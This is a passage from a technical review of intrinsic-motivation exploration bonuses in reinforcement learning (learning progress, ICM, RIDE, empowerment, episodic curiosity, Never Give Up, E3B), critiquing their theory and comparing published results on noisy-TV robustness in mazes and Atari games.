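The logarithm makes LPM reward proportional improvement. If the error in a room starts at 1 and halves on every visit, LPM gives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, each time, while the plain difference gives 0.5, then 0.25, and keeps shrinking. The bonus for static stops when the error reaches the level set by the noise, but a perfectly predictable wall has no noise, so its error can keep falling. Reducing that error from 0.001 to 0.000001 gives a reward of 6.9, ten times the reward for halving an error of 1. An agent could therefore collect a large reward by perfecting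 its predictions of a place it already knows, until the limits of training stop the improvement.

### Does the bonus track information gain?

Hou and colleagues call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which should mean that an experience with more information always earns a larger bonus. What they prove is a lower bound,

r_bonus ≥ information gain / c

where c is a positive constant. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Neither result guarantees that the two rise together.

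With two candidate models and c = 1, a larger information gain can earn a smaller bonus. If the agent considers both models equally likely, and new data are 10,000 times as probable under one as under the other, the information gain is 0.69 nats and the bonus in the theorem is 4.6. If the agent initially gives one model a 10% chance, and the data are 50 times as probable under that model as under the other, the information gain is 1.54 nats but the bonus is 3.5. Both cases meet the theorem's conditions, so the bonus is not monotone in information gain in the usual sense.

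The bonus in the theorem also differs slightly from the one in the algorithm. The theorem's bonus averages the earlier error over all the models the agent considered possible, whereas g estimates the average error of the models the agent actually trained.

A second theorem is meant to show why LPM needs an average. In the proof, comparing the updated model with a single earlier model gives a negative bonus even though the agent has gained information. This requires the earlier model to fit the new data better than the updated one. But Hou and colleagues choose the updated model that best fits the data, so no such earlier model can exist. Real training may not find the best fit, and an average may well make the bonus more stable, but the proof doesn't establish that an average is necessary.

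### How well LPM performed

The strongest evidence for LPM is experimental. In the test with repeated and random pairs of digits, its bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent's bonus took about 400 steps, and until then it differed enough between the two kinds to draw an agent towards the random pairs. Episodic Novelty through Temporal Distance (EDT), which rewards observations far from those in a memory of the current episode, kept giving a larger bonus for the random pairs.

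Hou and colleagues tested the agents in the three-room maze without a task reward and averaged ten runs. LPM visited 1,434 of the 2,176 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the random photographs, the most of any method in both conditions. Hou and colleagues write that LPM also visited the most states without noise, but the caption to their graph lists EDT as the best there, with 1,276. LPM's overall average of 1,347.6 implies that it visited about 1,269. The seven-state difference is too small to matter, and LPM had the highest average across the three conditions, 95 states more than the next method. However, LPM also visited about 13% more states with the noisy wall than without noise, so differences of this size may be weak evidence of how well a method handles noise.

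The MountainCar test gives the clearest comparison. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured the percentage each agent visited, over five runs. IDF rewards prediction error on inverse-dynamics features, and EME, like EDT, gives an episodic bonus based on distances between states.

| Method | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
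|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 | 33.1 |
| EDT | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 | 34.9 |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 | 38.5 |
| AMA | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 | 60.0 |
| EME | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 | 63.6 |
| IDF | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 | 85.9 |

Noise hurt LPM much less than it hurt the other methods, and the contrast with IDF is too large to be chance. But LPM came fifth out of seven without noise. With noise, it led the ensemble by six percentage points, and their ranges overlap. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about seven points, so five runs can't show which of the two is better. Part of each method's drop under noise comes from driving time lost while the noise freezes the car.

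Hou and colleagues compared task scores in Atari games with and without the random photographs. LPM did best in four of six comparisons. With the photographs, its score was 3.9% lower in Space Invaders, 4.7% lower in Up'n Down, and 0.3% higher in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in the original Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero when the photographs were added.

In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. LPM's bonus faded as the agent exhausted the area it knew, then jumped when the agent entered a new region at around 20 million steps. The fading suggests that endlessly perfecting familiar predictions wasn't a serious problem in this game.

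When noise isn't the main obstacle, a simpler bonus can work as well. In Lava-Crossing, ICM reached the goal about as often as LPM. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards within the same kind of world-model agent and found that simple curiosity bonuses often did as well as more elaborate ones. Plain prediction error did especially well in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools.

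### Forgetting and relearning

An agent might also earn reward by forgetting something and relearning it, unless it measures progress on a fixed test. On such a test, when the error in a room rises from 0.25 to 1, the agent loses 0.75 in reward, and relearning the room only earns that back. With discounting, the agent ends up slightly worse off because the loss comes first.

An agent can keep earning rewards by forgetting and relearning the same things if it measures progress only on its current experience. For example, its network might be too small to remember two rooms at once. The agent studies room A until its error falls from 1 to 0.25, and earns 0.75. Meanwhile, the network forgets room B, so the agent earns another 0.75 by relearning it. By the time the agent returns to A, the network has forgotten that room too. If each stay takes ten steps, the agent earns an average of 0.075 per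 step for as long as it keeps alternating. γ-Progress and LPM both calculate the bonus on the agent's current experience, so their formulas don't rule this out. But both also train on stored past experience, which makes forgetting less likely.

Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for rewarding the size of any change in error, whether the error rises or falls, so that forgetting a task draws the agent back to it. If a task changes, or the agent starts to forget it, the error rises and ordinary progress becomes negative, which drives the agent away just when it needs more practice. Chartouny and colleagues cite an experiment in which exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% of people's choices within three or four trials of a task change.

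With absolute values, though, the agent is rewarded for forgetting as well as relearning. In the fixed test above, it would earn 1.5 over a full cycle instead of nothing. Errors in the estimate also stop cancelling out. Suppose a television shows random numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the model has already learned to predict the average. The agent compares its mean squared error over 100 frames with the mean over the next 100. Although there is no real progress, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2. The ordinary difference averages zero, but its absolute value averages about 0.16. Replacing negative values with zero would still leave an average of about 0.08. Either change would restore a permanent reward for noise. Averaging over more frames would reduce that reward but make the agent slower to respond to real learning.

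Rewarding an agent for the absolute size of changes in its beliefs creates a related problem. Viteri and colleagues imagined an agent that doesn't know the values of four fair bits. It can see all four at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possibilities, seeing all four at once gives a reward of 1.875, while seeing three separately gives 1 for each bit, or 3 in total, so the agent chooses to learn less. If the reward were information gain, the agent would choose to see all four, because that gives 4 bits of information instead of 3.

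### Progress that teaches nothing useful

An agent can make real progress in compression without learning anything worthwhile. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk in which a computer generates a long string of seemingly random bits from a short seed. An agent that doesn't know the seed has to store the whole string. Once it looks up the seed, it can store the seed and the short generating program instead, and the saving counts as progress. A longer string gives a larger reward, and a new seed would let the agent collect the reward again.

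The trick depends on how the agent measures the complexity of a description. If only the length of the program counts, the agent can write a short program that tries every possible seed, so finding the real seed doesn't shorten the description. But an agent with limited computing power can't try every seed, and compression progress was intended for such agents. Looks suggests giving more weight to data that matter, such as human faces or the contents of books, but the designer would then have to decide what matters.

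Even a compressor with unlimited computing power can reward the wrong choice. Viteri and colleagues analysed a machine with two buttons, one that reveals an unknown fact and one that gives a random bit. All later observations repeat the first. Both buttons produce records of the same form, so a compressor without prior information about which button is informative cannot distinguish the fact from noise. They prove that pressing the uninformative button is an optimal policy for at least one of the two ways of wiring the buttons.

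The total reward in this example can be infinite. Each step compares two compressors on a longer record than the step before, so the terms don't cancel as they do on a fixed test. Viteri and colleagues constructed a description language in which the best compressor keeps a copy of the whole record. Each new observation makes the copy out of date, and replacing it earns at least one unit of reward. They chose this language deliberately, and in another one the rewards stop after the first update. But the example shows that a bonus for progress doesn't have to run out, even when the agent has only one unknown fact to learn.

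### Do people follow learning progress?

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) inspired Hou and colleagues. In its online experiment, 382 people guessed which of two foods cartoon monsters liked. Three families of monsters followed rules of increasing difficulty, while the fourth family's preferences were random. After 15 practice trials with each family, people chose among the families for 250 trials. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible for a test and let the other group choose as they liked.

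Statistical models that included learning progress predicted people's choices best. Yet the group preparing for a test spent 36.9% of its time on the random family, compared with 23.4% for the other group and 25% expected by chance. According to Ten and colleagues, sensitivity to progress steered people away from the random family, but people also paid attention to how often they were right, which made the difficult families attractive to those who wanted to learn. The study supports the idea that people monitor their progress, but not that this keeps them from wasting time on noise.

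Learning progress also explained only part of people's curiosity in other experiments. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) let people move between environments with noisy but learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay when they were making more progress, but their choice of where to go next also depended on how new an environment looked. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, twelve adults looked more at robots with animate behaviour than at robots that moved randomly or repetitively.

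Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built an environment closer to a noisy television. People moved through 61 states, shown as pictures, in search of one of three goals worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. Along the way, one action led to a random member of a group of 50 states. From there, one action always led back to the main path, and the other two led to another random state in the group. Each person had to reach a goal five times, but the setup in effect let them find only one of the three.

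The 57 people in the analysis explored the random part more when the goal they had found was worth less, which made sense, since they knew that better goals existed. But those who had found the 2-franc goal searched for about as long in each later round, although an ideal information-seeker would have lost interest. Some people who already had the 4-franc goal also went back to the random part, where they had nothing more to gain. Confusion doesn't explain this well, since 30 of the 57 could afterwards reconstruct the whole path to the goal.

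A model in which people seek novelty matched this behaviour better than models in which they seek surprise or information gain. An earlier experiment, *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), also supported novelty-seeking. People in both experiments were looking for a reward, and the earlier study suggests that seeking uncertainty might make more sense for people asked to draw an accurate map.

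## Does it help to reward only what the agent can control?

Rewarding only what the agent can control protects it from noise it can't influence, such as leaves moving in the wind, but often fails when the agent's own actions trigger the noise. A bonus called empowerment doesn't reward random results, but it can reward control that serves no purpose.

### How ICM filters observations

Pathak and colleagues designed ICM around three kinds of change in what an agent sees: changes caused by its own actions; changes it cannot control but that can affect it, such as the movement of a car with another driver; and changes it can neither control nor be affected by, such as fluttering leaves. They wanted ICM's features to capture the first two kinds and leave out the third.

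ICM has three parts:

1. An encoder φ turns each observation into features. In the original version, it reduced four stacked greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels to 288 numbers.
2. An inverse model g guesses the action from the features of two successive observations, φ(xₜ) and φ(xₜ₊₁).
3. A forward model F predicts the next features from the current features and the action.

The bonus is the forward model's error, with a constant η to set its scale:

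r_bonus = (η/2) ‖F(φ(xₜ), aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

All three parts train together to minimise 0.8 L_inv + 0.2 L_fwd. L_inv is small when g gives a high probability to the action the agent took, and L_fwd is half the forward model's squared error. With L_fwd alone, the encoder could give every observation the same features, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. L_inv prevents this because identical features carry no information about the action.

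Let m be the change in view that the agent's own movement causes, and ℓ the fluttering of the leaves. If the leaves flutter in the same way whatever the agent does, then

p(a | m, ℓ) = p(a | m)

The leaves don't help the inverse model predict the action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. Any flutter that remains in the features makes the forward model's predictions harder, so training mildly pushes the encoder to remove it. Once the flutter is gone from the features, the agent gets no bonus for it.

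Pathak and colleagues tested this in the Doom maze by covering 40% of the agent's view with white noise. From a start about 270 steps from the goal, the ICM agent still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted raw pixels had also solved this task without the noise, but struggled once the noise was added. From the farthest room, without noise, ICM succeeded in 66% of runs and the pixel version in none. Each method had three runs, so 66% presumably means two successes.

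Rewarding only what the agent can control may not protect it from static in every maze. In the DMLab tests, static that the agent did not control still cut ICM's reward by almost half.

### What the filter keeps and what it loses

ICM keeps rewarding noise that the agent triggers with a button, because the inverse model can infer the button press from the change in the picture. If each observation is a single frame, the encoder processes the frames before and after the press separately, so it cannot record only that the picture changed. It has to give different pictures different features so that the inverse model can compare them.

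An encoder that receives several stacked frames could encode only that a change occurred, and the forward model could predict that from the action. But the inverse task is just as easy when the features also include the picture, so training may not produce such features. Noise of this kind slowed agents with inverse-dynamics features in the Unity maze and eliminated most of their coverage in the MountainCar test of *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. According to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), nobody has found a general way to learn features for a surprise bonus that are robust to noise.

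The filter can also remove too much. Burda and colleagues warn that inverse-dynamics features may leave out important things that the agent cannot affect immediately. Suppose a lever opens a gate 20 steps later. By then the agent is doing something else, so the opening gate doesn't help the inverse model predict the current action. If the encoder drops the gate, the agent gets no bonus for discovering what the lever does. The car with another driver doesn't help the inverse model either, although Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep it.

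How much this matters in ordinary games is unclear. Inverse-dynamics features did better than features from a fixed random network in only 55% of the Atari games that Burda and colleagues tested. Their advantage was clearer when agents moved to new levels of Super Mario Bros. Training on the first level helped agents with either kind of features on a level with similar colours, but it helped only those with inverse-dynamics features on a level with a different colour scheme.

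### RIDE: rewarding the size of a change

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, kept ICM's features but changed what earns the bonus. Their agent is rewarded for how far an action moves the features, whether or not the forward model predicted the move:

r_bonus = ‖φ(xₜ₊₁) − φ(xₜ)‖ / √N_ep(xₜ₊₁)

N_ep is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode. Without this count, an agent could go back and forth forever between two states with very different features. This happened when Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed the count. In a 12-room MiniGrid maze, the agent visited at most ten different states per episode, compared with about 100 for the full method. But an agent rewarded only for low counts solved none of their tasks.

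To prevent another exploit, the encoder never trains on the agent's reward. Otherwise, the agent might learn to spread its features farther apart and collect a larger bonus for the same behaviour.

RIDE's bonus doesn't fade as the agent learns to predict its surroundings. After training in a seven-room maze, its bonus for opening a door was still about seven times its bonus for turning, while ICM's bonuses for the two were almost equal. A lasting bonus helps most when every episode has a new layout. In ten-room mazes without any task reward, RIDE reached all ten rooms, while a count-based agent reached the fourth, RND the third and ICM the second. When the maze stayed the same, the gap was much smaller, and even ICM reached the sixth room.

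The researchers tested action-dependent noise with a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent chose a certain action. ICM's performance dropped and the count-based agent took longer to learn, but RIDE still did well. They attribute this to RIDE's features, which ignore whatever the agent cannot influence. That explanation fits things like moving leaves, which the agent does not control, better than it fits this ball. The ball's colour change reveals the agent's action, so it should stay in the features.

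The episodic count may explain the result better. MiniGrid has only six colours, so an agent that stands still and keeps changing the ball's colour soon sees the same observations again. By the hundredth press in an episode, it has seen each one about 17 times, and the bonus for a press has fallen to about a quarter of its initial value. Like other exact counts, this one would fail with an unlimited supply of random photographs, so the test is weak evidence about televisions with more variety.

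A large change can also be bad for the task. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tried RIDE in a grid with moving obstacles, where chasing an obstacle earns a large bonus but a collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point from the task reward. The penalty outweighed the bonus, so the agent learned to avoid the obstacles. Without such a penalty, the task reward would not deter the agent from chasing them.

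### Counting where the character is

*Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* uses the inverse task to find the player's character on the screen, and then counts visits to its location. The model divides each frame into a 9-by-9 grid. For the square in row i and column j, it calculates a score for every possible action, e(i, j), and an attention weight, α(i, j). The weights add up to 1, and the model's guess is

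p(a) = softmax( Σᵢⱼ α(i, j) e(i, j) )

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To guess well, the model has to put most of its weight on the squares that reveal the action, which usually contain the character. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the chicken moves when the player presses a button but the cars do not, so the model attends to the chicken.

The agent then receives a count-based bonus:

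r_bonus = 1/√n(x, y, c, R)

Here (x, y) is the square with the most weight, c is a room label that comes from grouping frames that look alike, and R is the task reward so far in the episode. Including R makes familiar places count as new after the agent picks up a key, when they may be worth visiting again.

The table compares versions of the method, all built on A2C, a standard learning algorithm. Scores are the best averages reached within 100 million steps, over three runs. The version in the last column uses the character's true location and room from the game's memory.

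| Game | No bonus | Room and reward only | Full method | True location and room |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 13 | 9 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| Frostbite | 1,099 | 941 | 4,260 | 4,418 |
| Seaquest | 2,401 | 2,056 | 5,169 | 6,113 |
| Private Eye | 574 | 5,458 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| Venture | 0 | 77 | 204 | 1,100 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, almost all of the gain comes from knowing where the character is, and the learned location works as well as the true one. In Private Eye, the learned location adds nothing, but true information raises the score more than fourfold. Many of the game's rooms look alike, which makes them hard to label correctly. In Venture, leaving out R raised the full method's score from 204 to 1,374, so the choice of what to count can matter as much as finding the character.

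These games had no television, but the formula suggests how the method would respond to one. If a button changed the picture, the model would probably attend to the screen as well as the character. The count would record only which square it attended to, not which picture appeared. While the room and the task reward stayed the same, there would be only 81 possible entries, so the bonus would fade. The room label is a weak point because it depends on the whole frame. A photograph that filled the view could be labelled a new room, and an endless supply of photographs could produce endless new labels.

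### Why empowerment ignores random channels

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions determine what it later observes. In its simplest form, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

where A is the action, S′ is what the agent observes next, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the action helps to predict the outcome. The first entropy is large when many outcomes are possible. The second is large when the outcome stays uncertain even after the agent has chosen, and it counts against the agent. As *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains, empowerment therefore requires both variety and control.

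If each button on a four-button remote selects its own channel, four outcomes are possible and the button determines which one occurs, so the remote is worth 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If every button selects one of the four channels at random, the outcomes are just as varied, but knowing the button doesn't help to predict them, so the remote is worth 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If the agent can also leave the remote alone, it controls whether a random picture appears. That choice is worth at most 1 bit, however many pictures the television can show.

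*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) presents empowerment as an alternative to bonuses that an agent can earn from noise. An agent seeking empowerment looks for the most controllable relations between actions and outcomes, even if the outcomes earn no task reward.

An agent rewarded for empowerment would prefer a television to a junction with four exits, as long as the remote worked properly. A remote that reliably selects any of 100 channels is worth log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, while the junction is worth 2. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, acknowledge that an agent may gain high empowerment from controlling variables that don't matter. They avoid this by restricting the measure to variables that the designer chooses.

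Some recent methods combine empowerment with a model of cause and effect. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the causal influence of states and actions on rewards to guide exploration, and *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the causal links it discovers as a simplified model of the environment. To exclude a noisy television, the bonus also has to depend on whether the agent can choose the result, because pressing the button causes the picture to change even when the agent can't choose which picture appears.

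### Why empowerment is hard to estimate

The formula above covers only one step ahead. In a world with a limited number of states, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can find the maximum. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) used it for an agent in such a world, but found it intractable for Dreamer, an agent with a learned world model, and so assumed that Dreamer acted randomly instead of finding the best way to choose actions.

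Empowerment is much harder to compute over more steps. Crafter, a survival game, has 17 actions, so there are about two trillion different sequences of ten actions. Recent methods therefore replace sequences with a set of learned skills, which are policies that each lead somewhere different. Empowerment is then the information that the choice of skill gives about later states. An imperfect set of skills underestimates empowerment, because the agent may have options it hasn't learned to use.

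Estimates of empowerment can also be too high. In a deterministic world with continuous positions, two paths count as different outcomes even if they run a millimetre apart. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) add a little random noise to the actions so that nearby paths overlap and no longer count as separate options. When Ji and colleagues measured empowerment over all 42 variables of a simulated ant, one version of their estimator similarly gave high values for tiny movements, and the ant learned nothing useful.

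Garg and colleagues estimate empowerment from recorded experience alone. Their estimate was high where corridors met in a maze and low in dead ends. In another maze it collapsed at the entrances to teleporters, where the agent could not control which exit it would come out of. This is the right response to randomness that the agent's own movement triggers. But the researchers could only judge these estimates by eye, because nobody can calculate the true values in continuous environments. Four older methods they adapted for comparison did worse. One gave almost every place the maximum value, and another gave values with practically no upper limit.

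### Keeping options open instead of finding out

Even with a perfect estimate of control, the agent earns reward for having options, whether or not it learns anything about them. An agent at a junction with four exits receives 2 bits at every step, however well it knows all four. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever earns a total of 200 bits. Reading a sign in a dead end might teach the agent something new, but it earns no reward unless the knowledge later gives the agent more control. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* notes that exploring what is controllable may improve an agent's model as a side effect, but that the two aims are not equivalent.

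Ji and colleagues' agents show both the strength and the weakness of this bonus. One policy seeks states with high empowerment, and a set of skills starts from there. The policy walked an ant to the centre of its arena and kept it there, since the ant could go in more directions from the centre than from beside a wall. It also moved a robot gripper behind some blocks and waited. Only the skills then took the ant across the arena and knocked the blocks around.

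In Crafter, the agent completed 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run without any task reward. The best earlier result for an intrinsic exploration method with the same amount of training was about 5.5. However, the researchers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, leaving out health and hunger because control over those would include the ability to make them worse. Many achievements in Crafter involve collecting materials and making tools, so this choice probably steered the agent towards achievements as well as away from useless control.

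Garg and colleagues changed the bonus to stop it from holding an agent in place. They train a network B to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere on the agent's path:

B(sₜ, aₜ) ≈ max over k of E(sₖ)

The maximum includes states the agent has already passed through, so it can visit a junction and move on without losing the bonus. The bonus also shrinks to zero by halfway through training. With five runs per method, this version sped up learning in several maze and robot-arm tasks where the agent had to reach a goal, and made little difference in the others compared with using no bonus. Adding it to RND also improved on RND alone in the robot-arm task and two of the mazes, which suggests that a reward for control works better alongside a novelty bonus than in place of one.

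## Does a memory of the current episode prevent fixation?

A memory of the current episode stops an agent from repeatedly earning a bonus for the same few images, because each image counts as familiar once it is in memory. It gives less protection against a television that keeps showing new images. The agent wipes the memory when the episode ends, so the same images can earn a bonus again in the next episode.

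### Novelty as distance in steps

Episodic curiosity, the method that Savinov and colleagues tested against ICM in the DMLab mazes, counts an observation as new if it is more than a few steps away from everything in memory. The agent computes the bonus at every step:

1. An embedding network turns the current observation into a list of 512 numbers, e.
2. A comparator network compares e with each stored embedding eᵢ. Its output, cᵢ, estimates the probability that the two observations lie within k steps of each other.
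3. The 90th percentile of these scores is the similarity between the observation and the memory, C.
4. The bonus is b = α(β − C), where α sets its scale.
5. If b is above a threshold, the agent adds e to the memory. The memory holds 200 embeddings, and once it is full, each new one replaces an old one at random.

In the mazes, k was 5, β was 0.5 and the threshold was 0. The bonus therefore ranged from 0.5α in a place far from every memory to −0.5α in a familiar one, so the agent lost a little reward by lingering in familiar places. The choice of β also affects whether an agent prefers long or short episodes. The threshold is necessary because an agent that stored every observation would always be one step from its latest memory and would never earn a bonus.

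Savinov and colleagues chose the 90th percentile because the highest score is too sensitive to single errors by the networks. With a full memory, the 90th percentile is roughly the 20th-highest score, so about 20 memories have to be close before a place counts as familiar. An agent that has just arrived somewhere new can therefore earn a bonus for up to about 20 steps by standing still, and the bonus is the same whether it faces a blank wall or a television.

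### Why changing the channel earns little

The two networks learn from pairs of observations in the agent's own experience, with pairs at most k steps apart as examples of "close" and pairs much further apart as examples of "far". Changing the channel takes one step, so the old picture and the new one form a close pair. If the comparator has learned this, C is near 1 and the agent gets no bonus, however unpredictable the new picture is. The same applies to the shots that occupied the ICM agent.

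Savinov and Lillicrap's second reason is that a television with a limited number of shows runs out of new ones. If every picture is different, this reason fails, and the first holds only if the comparator classifies each new picture as one step away.

### Results against ICM

Savinov and colleagues trained the networks in two ways. In the offline version, the networks learned from 2.5 million steps of random play before the agent's training began. In the online version, they kept learning from the agent's latest experience. The table shows averages over 30 runs. The first two columns give the task reward in mazes where the agent started far from the goal and in mazes with doors. The third gives the area the agent covered without any task reward. The position bonus uses the agent's true coordinates.

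| Method | Distant goal | Doors | Area covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO, no bonus | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 |
| ICM | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 |
| Episodic curiosity, offline | 24.7 | 8.5 | 475 |
| Episodic curiosity, online | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 |
| Position bonus | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 |

Both versions reached the distant goal at least twice as often as ICM and covered more than six times the area. ICM is a weak baseline, though, because it covered less ground than PPO with no bonus. Episodic curiosity covered about two and a half times as much area as PPO. In easier mazes, where the agent sometimes started in the same room as the goal, the offline version did no better than PPO (26.2 against 27.0), while the online version scored 41.6.

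The method also made training 1.84 times slower than plain PPO, compared with 1.09 times for ICM, and its networks added 13 million parameters to an agent that had 1.7 million.

### Images the network has never seen

Because the comparator is learned, it can be wrong about unfamiliar images. Savinov and colleagues tested this by training the networks in one kind of level and using them in another. Networks trained on all 30 levels of a DMLab collection still helped, with a score of 19.3 for the distant goal. With networks trained only in a single room whose wall textures never changed, the agent scored 0.8 and covered an area of 43, far worse than with no bonus.

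Even moderate errors can cause this. Replacing the comparator with a simpler formula lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from about 93% to 78%, and the agent did worse than plain PPO.

The televisions that Savinov and colleagues added to the mazes were a milder test because they covered only a quarter of the view. The comparator could learn to ignore that corner and judge distance from the walls. Still, the offline version's score for the distant goal fell from 24.7 to 13.8 with three pictures, 10.2 with ten and 7.4 with thirty. PPO scored 6.3 with thirty pictures, so the method had lost most of its advantage, though harder navigation probably caused part of the drop.

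A photograph that fills the whole view would be even harder to judge, since nothing in it shows where the agent is. If the comparator outputs 0.5 for every memory because half of its training pairs were close, then with β = 0.5 the bonus is zero. This is less than the agent would get in a new place but more than the −0.5α it gets in a familiar one, so once it has explored everything within easy reach, it gets a higher bonus by looking at photographs.

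### Never Give Up

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined an episodic memory with a lifelong measure of novelty. Their agent stores features f(x) learned by guessing its own actions, as in ICM, and estimates how often it has visited similar states in the current episode:

r_episodic = 1 / (√(Σ K(f(x), fᵢ)) + c)

The sum runs over the nearest stored features, fᵢ, and c is a small constant. K is 1 for an identical state and about 0.001 for one at the typical distance between neighbours, so a stored state has to be very similar to count as a visit. The full bonus is

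r_bonus = r_episodic × min(max(a, 1), 5)

where a is the RND error, rescaled so that an average error gives 1. A state that is new to the agent's whole experience can thus earn up to five times the episodic bonus. The factor never falls below 1, so even a state the agent has visited thousands of times earns the full episodic bonus again in the next episode. The researchers wanted this because a familiar place may lead to somewhere the agent hasn't explored yet.

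The test used a maze whose wall segments changed colour at random at every step. Touching a wall ended the episode, and there was no task reward. With the learned features, the agent explored each branch as far as it could before turning back. With features from an untrained network, it learned to avoid the walls but had no reason to explore, because moving back and forth between two squares produced new observations. RND also failed to explore. The colours changed whatever the agent did, and the learned features can filter out that kind of noise. The test doesn't cover noise the agent controls, such as a television with a remote control.

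The method was the first to score above zero in Pitfall without demonstrations or hand-made features. Its full version averaged 8,400 points and visited about 46 rooms per episode. In a simpler version with a single policy, the lifelong factor raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge from 3,000 to 8,700, but in Pitfall the average was higher without it (15,200 against 9,400). The Pitfall difference is uncertain because there were three runs and their scores varied widely. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that Pitfall's on-screen timer may be partly responsible, since it makes every frame slightly different and so creates false novelty.

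These results took 35 billion frames of play. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* trained its own version for 50 million steps, and that version earned no reward in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Elliptical bonuses

A timer does more damage when an agent counts exact observations. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) examined three methods that included an episodic count: RIDE, AGAC and NovelD. NovelD rewards a move to a state with a higher RND error, but only on the first visit in an episode. All three methods failed to learn a MiniGrid task without the count. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, NovelD failed even with the count, because the observation includes a timer and therefore never repeats.

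Counting only part of the observation helped, but the right part depended on the task. When NovelD counted the agent's positions, it solved a task with several rooms but failed one called Freeze. When it counted the game's text messages instead, it solved Freeze but failed the task with several rooms.

Their own method, E3B, replaces the count with a measure that works on continuous features:

r_bonus = φ(sₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(sₜ), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

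The sum covers the earlier states of the episode, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that makes C invertible. The bonus is small if the agent has often seen features pointing in the same direction. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the agent has seen the features (1, 0) ten times. The bonus for seeing them again is 1/10.1, or about 0.1, while the bonus for (0, 1) is 1/0.1, or 10. If every state has its own feature, the bonus is close to one divided by the number of visits.

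The same formula gives E3B's bonus for noise that gets into the features. If n features of a fixed total size vary independently and at random, the bonus after t frames is about n/t. Henaff and colleagues used between 256 and 1,024 features. With 256 noisy features, the thousandth frame of static still earns about 0.26, while the thousandth frame of a blank wall earns about 0.001. The bonus for static fades slowly during an episode and starts again in the next.

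E3B therefore depends on its features to filter out noise. Like ICM, it learns them by predicting the agent's actions, which doesn't remove noise that an action triggers. In the MiniGrid tasks where dropping an object recoloured the floor, Joseph and colleagues found that E3B's success rate fell to nearly zero. Their test put E3B at a disadvantage, though, because the agent planned in imagined sequences of about 15 steps, and the episodic memory covered only those steps instead of a whole episode.

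### When the agent should forget

A global bonus, such as RND or an ordinary visit count, uses everything the agent has seen in training. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compares global and episodic bonuses in a MiniHack task where the agent crosses several rooms with deadly lava walls. Both bonuses counted the agent's positions. The researchers varied the number of maps and chose one at random for each episode. The table shows the average reward over five runs.

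| Number of maps | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The global bonus fails when there are many maps because a position that was a dead end on one map may hold the goal on another. By then, the agent has used up the bonus for that position and has little reason to go back.

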